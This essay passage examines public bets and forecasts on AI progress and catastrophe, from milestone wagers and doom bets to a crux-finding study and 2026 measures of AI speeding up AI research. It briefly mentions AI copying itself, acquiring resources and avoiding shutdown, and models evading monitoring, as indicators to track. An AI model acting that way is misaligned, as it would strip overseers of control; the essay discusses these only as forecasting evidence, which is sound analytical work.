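In April 2022 an online post put the chance at more than 30% that the world was three to seven years from extremely dangerous AI. It urged the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that funds work on AI risk, to sound the alarm. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought the claim overstated. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), they listed seven milestones and offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one would happen. They offered even odds for a closing date of January 1, 2026, and asked for 3 to 1 in their own favor for 2030. Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against their $500 on the earlier date, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against their $500 on the later one.

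| Milestone | Threshold | Barnett's later assessment |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | Above 80% in every subject | Guessing alone scores 25% |
| One very large training run | More than 10^30 calculations, or hardware worth $1 billion at cloud prices | The existing trend would get there in about 3.5 years |
| MATH, competition problems | Above 90% without a calculator | About 80% of the problems are routine |
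| APPS, competition-level programming | Above 80% correct with a single answer | Wrong programs could pass the tests |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold medal | Easier than Christiano had suggested |
| Robot that washes and stacks dishes | Errors below 1%, in less than 120% of human time | Probably a sound choice |
| Tesla's self-driving cars | Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive farther than that in a lifetime |

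These terms were far more complete than those of 1995, which had left phrases like "fertile cropland" undefined. Barnett and Besiroglu specified which document would count for each benchmark, and in a dispute over the robot they would have emailed the lead author of the work. But the Tesla milestone required the company to publish its error rates, so the cars could have become good enough without meeting it.

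Barnett explained that the bet used benchmarks because people with rival views of AI all expected good scores before AGI. This made the list acceptable to both sides. A critic noted that somebody who gave the alarming claim a 30% chance had no obvious reason to accept a bet that required 50% or 75% confidence. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so such a person should think them much likelier than AGI itself. He was right, but this also limited what anyone could learn from the bet, because AI could pass all the milestones without AGI being close.

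The odds were also easy to misread. Barnett expected to lose the 2030 bet, but took it because at 3 to 1 he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even. Helm-Burger stood to gain a third of his stake over nearly eight years, or less than 4% a year, which one commenter thought worse than an index fund. The low return may help explain why so few people who expected AGI soon took the offer.

Within three months a Google model had made a large jump on MATH. Barnett then downloaded the problems and found that many were simple and that the previous best score, 6.9%, came from a version of GPT-2, a small and already dated model. Mostly because of these findings, he cut his estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. He conceded on March 16, 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, although he had not yet strictly lost. For example, GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but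 the terms required more than 80% in each subject. Besiroglu conceded that December. The 2025 Olympiad result later met another of the milestones.

Barnett mainly concluded from the MATH result that the test had been easy, and he did not take his loss as strong evidence for the view he had bet against. Over about two years, his median date for AI that would "radically transform the human condition" moved from around 2070 to 2047, but he said that his basic model was the same. He still saw a wide gap between scoring well on tests and transforming an economy. Simon had similarly distinguished intermediate conditions from welfare, but Barnett applied the distinction to tests he had chosen himself. In that respect he was closer to Ehrlich, who belittled metal prices after losing on them. Barnett's criticism was much more useful, however, because he went through the list item by item and paid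 early.

One commenter argued that if slow progress would have refuted the claim of short timelines, then fast progress should have led Barnett to accept it. This is half right, because the bet could have provided some evidence for the claim but much stronger evidence against it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI had a 95% chance of passing two milestones by 2026 if dangerous AI was close and a 50% chance if it was not. Someone who initially put the chance that dangerous AI was close at 30% would raise it to 45% if AI passed the milestones and lower it to about 4% if it did not.

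The two sides were also forecasting slightly different things. In *Updating my AI timelines*, from December 2022, Barnett gave dates for AI that could push world economic growth above 30 percent a year. He added that AI could probably become dangerous well before then. The post that provoked the bet was about danger, so his late dates for economic change contradicted it less than they seemed to.

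### Eight tasks out of ten

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent skeptic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on a broader test in December 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the terms. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Brundage wins and Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. These terms favor Brundage only if he is at least about 91% confident of winning. Both men have promised to donate their stakes whatever happens, so the result decides only who picks the charity.

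An ordinary adult might manage four of the tasks, though the list sets a high standard for some of them. The AI must follow a new film, understand a new novel, write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts, and quickly learn almost any new video game. Two more tasks require professional skill: writing persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert. The last four are to write Pulitzer-caliber books, write Oscar-caliber screenplays, make Nobel-caliber discoveries, and translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

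In the 1995 offer, each trend carried its own stake. Marcus and Brundage's bet has a single threshold, so Brundage loses as much with seven successes as with none, and wins with eight. If the tasks were independent and equally hard, he would need about an 89% chance on each to justify the odds. The level of the threshold also determines which tasks matter. Barnett and Besiroglu lost as soon as AI passed any two of seven milestones, so the easiest ones decided their bet and the dishwashing robot hardly mattered. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so his bet depends mainly on the hardest ones.

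Three of those tasks require prize-caliber work, which has no agreed measure. AI must be able to do eight of the ten tasks for Brundage to win, so it must be able to do at least one of these three. Pulitzer juries and Oscar voters pick the best work of a particular year, so a prize does not mark a fixed level of quality, and Nobel committees often wait decades to see whether a discovery matters. A place on a real shortlist would be a firmer criterion, but Marcus and Brundage wanted to count what AI could do with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task, even if nobody had tried it. They left such questions to a panel of judges on whom both must agree. The panel has "broad discretion" and may take months to decide.

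Negotiation narrowed the mathematics task. It originally covered "arbitrary" proofs, which could have included ones that rely on hundreds of pages of other work. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, he and Ernest Davis, who had framed the task, revised it together. The AI must now translate 20 out of 20 papers from different areas, using only results that are in existing computer libraries or within a limited amount of further reading. Litt and Davis had not yet set that limit when the terms appeared.

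The bet remains open until the end of 2027. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. AI has advanced so much since then that the figure is a poor guide to the bet's prospects at the end of 2026.

### What Simon and Ehrlich could have done differently

Christiano and Yudkowsky spent hours looking for a disagreement to bet on, and Marcus and Brundage wrote their terms together. Simon and Ehrlich exchanged challenges in print. Barnett and Besiroglu came closest to repeating the 1995 offer by publishing their own list and waiting for takers. They found two takers, partly because their mistakes favored the other side.

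Who chose the tests also mattered. In earlier essays, Marcus had proposed most of the ten tasks as things that would impress him, and Brundage agreed to be judged by them. The equivalent in 1995 would have been for Ehrlich to bet that one of Simon's own measures, such as life expectancy, would get worse. That would have been foolish at even odds, but not necessarily at longer ones. Suppose Ehrlich gave a fall in life expectancy a 40% chance and Simon gave it 5%, as in the earlier illustration. Ehrlich could then have staked $1,000 to win $4,000, and both men would have expected to profit.

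Stating probabilities would also have helped with the rest of the list. If Simon and Ehrlich had each written a percentage beside all fifteen trends, they would have seen that they agreed about carbon dioxide and could have dropped it. They might have been left with very little to bet on, as Christiano and Yudkowsky were. Of these bettors, only Marcus and Brundage agreed beforehand on what a win would mean. They agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general, but did not say how they would interpret seven.

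## Forecasts of AI catastrophe and the evidence available beforehand

If a bet on whether AI will kill everyone is settled only after the outcome, someone who forecasts extinction can only lose, however good the reasons for the forecast. If the forecast is correct, nobody is left to pay or to learn from the result.

### Payment in advance

In January 2017 Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky avoided this problem by reversing the order of payment. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control ended the world before January 1, 2030 (Caplan 2017). If Yudkowsky is right, he will have had the $100 to spend beforehand. The main criterion is easy to apply, since Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on that date.

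The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the deal differed from any other loan. It differs very little, so the odds are weaker evidence of Yudkowsky's beliefs than they seem. If he could otherwise have borrowed at 2% a year above inflation, borrowing $100 would have cost him about $129 by 2030, and promising $200 made sense only if he thought he had at least a 35% chance of never having to pay. At 5% above inflation, a 6% chance was enough. Caplan described the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

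Yudkowsky also warned readers not to treat the bet as a firm forecast. He had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and he half-jokingly wanted to use Caplan's winning streak to help the world survive.

*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a repeat of the deal with Greg Colbourn, another pessimist about AI. Caplan paid him $250 for a promise of $500, again adjusted for inflation and due in 2030. Doubling the money in under four years is much harder to explain as a cheap loan. If Colbourn could borrow at 2%, he would have to put the chance of catastrophe at 46% or more for the bet to be worth taking, and at about 39% or more if he could borrow at 5%. Caplan wondered why pessimists don't borrow heavily to enjoy their last years. One likely reason is that lenders want security, and a borrower who has to lock up savings to get a loan has little extra to spend.

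Neither bet will settle much when it comes due. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% by 2100 but only 2% before 2030. If none has happened by 2030, that person should lower the 20% to about 18%. Survival to 2030 has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because both sides thought it very probable.

A reader of Caplan's who goes by entirelyuseless described an older bet that avoids this problem. The reader paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and Yudkowsky will owe $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds a superintelligent AI that does not share human values and the world survives. Survival would then be strong evidence, because the danger would have been present. But the evidence would come too late for anyone deciding whether to build such an AI. Forecasters who want evidence before that decision have to use intermediate conditions, the kind of indicator that Simon refused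 to bet on.

### The search for cruxes

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, looked for such indicators in April and May 2023. It brought together 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting contests, and two were experts in the field. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of them.

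The two groups disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people or almost no economy for at least a million years. The median skeptic began at 0.10% and the median concerned participant at 25%. After eight weeks of reading, written debate and video calls, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Even this small convergence owed little to the debate, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously.

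Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change at least one side's mind. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas, mostly for questions that would resolve by 2030. Every two weeks the researchers picked about 11 of the most promising and asked for quick forecasts on them. Forecasters then spent about an hour each on four questions. Participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and how likely a catastrophe would be given a "yes".

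The institute scores a question by how far its answer is expected to move a forecast, and calls the score the value of information. The calculation has three steps:

1. Write down the chance of a "yes", the forecast of catastrophe after a "yes" and the forecast after a "no". Weighted by their chances, the two later forecasts must average out to the present one.
2. Measure the present uncertainty. A common method charges a forecaster a penalty of −log₂(*p*), where *p* is the probability they gave to what actually happened. Someone at 25% expects a penalty of 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.415, or about 0.81.
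3. Work out the expected penalty once the answer is known. The drop is the value of the question. An oracle who revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would remove the whole penalty, so the drop can be given as a share of what the oracle would provide.

The first four rows below are examples from Rosenberg and colleagues. The rest follow from the logarithmic penalty, which reproduces the 5–10% they report for questions like these.

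| | Concerned forecaster | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Present forecast of catastrophe | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of a "yes" | 20% | 20% |
| Forecast after a "yes" | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Forecast after a "no" | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Expected penalty now | 0.811 | 0.081 |
| Expected penalty after the answer | 0.769 | 0.073 |
| Share of the oracle's value | 5% | 9% |

The two columns contain different questions, and a "yes" would be good news in the concerned forecaster's column but bad news in the skeptic's. This matches the institute's finding that the concerned group mostly wanted to know whether research on controlling AI would succeed, while the skeptics wanted to know whether lethal technologies would appear or an AI would harmfully seek power. Evidence that would change one group's forecasts often would not change the other's. The score also favors events that could plausibly happen. An event that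 would change every mind but has a one-in-a-thousand chance scores poorly, although it may be what a safety team should watch for.

Bringing two people's forecasts closer together is harder than informing each person. Each person's present forecast is the average of the forecasts they might later hold, so if both give a question the same chance of a "yes", they cannot expect its answer to narrow the gap between them. They have to disagree about how likely a "yes" is, so that either answer surprises one of them. The best such question was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A "yes" would worry the skeptics, who distrusted long theoretical arguments but said demonstrations would move them, while a "no" would reassure the concerned group. For the median pair, the researchers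 expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

This is a small result for so much work, but it fits the other findings. Both groups thought AI would very probably exceed human performance in most economically important fields by 2100. They disagreed much more about what would follow and when. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. The groups gave similar chances, 40% and 30% respectively, to a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years. Questions that resolve by 2030 cover only the first few years of either timetable.

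The institute has continued this work. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), published in a journal on risk, discussed the limits of such debates. In September 2025 the institute followed up by checking short-term forecasts from an earlier tournament. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, both experts and superforecasters had badly underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that then occurred. This should weaken the skeptics' assumption that the world usually changes slowly, but it should change their forecasts of catastrophe much less, because they had never thought that AI's abilities were the main point in dispute. In late 2025 the institute also began asking a panel of experts and superforecasters for new forecasts at regular intervals, and it planned to continue through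 2026 and beyond.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Faster AI research is an obvious candidate for an early indicator. If AI can improve AI, progress may outpace people's ability to check what they are building. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a METR pilot study, noted that some economic models predict many years of progress within months.

Several measurements were available by autumn 2026. In a securities filing that Infobae covered in October, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reported the share of code. It estimated the share of research in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's records for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Decrypt reported Google DeepMind's figures in October. The last row uses data that OpenAI's chief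 scientist released in November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026).

| Indicator | Company | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Code written by AI | Anthropic | Over 90% of contributions in September |
| Code written by AI | Google DeepMind | Most production code, with people steering or contributing to about 88% of changes |
| Research led by AI | Anthropic | 26% in August, up from under 1% in February |
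| Capability index | Anthropic | Rising about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 |
| Capability index | Google DeepMind | Rising at a steady rate |
| Pretraining loss | OpenAI | Falling about seven times as fast as in 2022–2025 |

AI writes most of the code at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, yet in October DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress. The share of code AI writes is therefore a poor proxy for the speed of research. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the training run. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. DeepMind's account changed within weeks, when The News International reported in November that Koray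 Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

The share of research led by AI is more relevant to the question, but Anthropic calculated it with ratings from its own models. Staff surveys may not be better. In a May review, METR (2026) judged that an Anthropic survey gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

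Capability indexes combine many benchmarks into one score, so they measure the results of research more directly. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up, 1.9, has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up. Readers cannot check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

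In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offered another explanation for the bend in Anthropic's curve. According to the blogger, OpenAI's progress doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Anthropic may have gotten the same benefit later. If so, the index would have bent upward whether or not AI was doing much of the research, and the bend is weak evidence for either view. METR's account still seems somewhat more likely for the most recent months, given what METR saw inside the company, but the public evidence does not rule out this alternative.

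Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. OpenAI measured this loss for 13 models, using its own code as the text. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and benefited all at once from two years of delayed research. This is plausible, and it would mean that the loss began falling about seven times faster partly because progress had been unusually slow before.

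The loss also doesn't measure much of what makes models capable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Most of the gains in those years came from later training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

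In 2026 the mismatch went the other way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note of December 5 on why OpenAI's loss broke from its trend while two capability indexes did not. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how much models gain from producing longer answers. Someone could therefore support a claim of acceleration by citing the loss, or dispute it by citing either index.

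### A threshold that an expectation can meet

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which the company can meet by observing a speed-up or by expecting one. In August, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just under two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on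 what it had observed from current models.

If only an observed speed-up counted, Anthropic and its reviewers could have argued for months about whether 1.97 was close enough to 2, even though the uncertainty in the estimates is far larger than that difference. Counting an expected speed-up as well lets the company act before the measurements are clear. But the company's own forecast then takes the place of a measurement, and outsiders cannot see much of the evidence behind it.

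No sensible person would accept a bet that the opponent could win just by expecting to win. A safety rule is different because its two possible errors do very different amounts of harm. Suppose an unnecessary precaution does 1 unit of harm and a missed danger does 50. The precaution is then worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. A rule that often gives false alarms can therefore be a good one, but its alarms are weak evidence of danger.

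People who want to act early can also cite the speed-up in AI progress. If progress has doubled in speed, a safeguard that takes a year to develop will arrive after what used to be two years of progress. Companies also use new models internally before releasing them, so harm could begin before outsiders know a model exists. Waiting until someone has measured the harm may leave too little time to prevent more of it.

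Skeptics can reasonably reply that AI would write more code and score higher on tests in the years before a disaster, but also in a future where it is useful and stays under control. In the institute's study, the median skeptic gave a 90% chance to powerful AI by 2100 but only a 0.12% chance to an existential catastrophe. Someone with these views can accept every row of the table above and remain unworried. The people most worried about AI tend to choose indicators that would rise before a catastrophe, but many of these would also rise without one, as carbon dioxide would have in the 1995 bet whichever side was right.

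Some indicators separate the two views better. Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic to OpenAI's proposal that companies agree on limits tied partly to loss, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan also suggested tracking how well models can evade monitoring, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). This measure is close to the demonstrations that the institute's skeptics said would shift their views. A model that can evade monitoring may never do so, and a skeptic could still reasonably ask to see it happen outside a test.

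According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's forecast is nonetheless more specific than Ehrlich's warnings about soil and forests, because it gives a range of loss in which new abilities should appear. But it is about what AI will be able to do, not whether anyone will be harmed. For the loss to be a useful indicator of catastrophe, both sides would have to state in advance how likely they think a catastrophe is if the loss reaches 0.70 by some date, and how likely if it does not.
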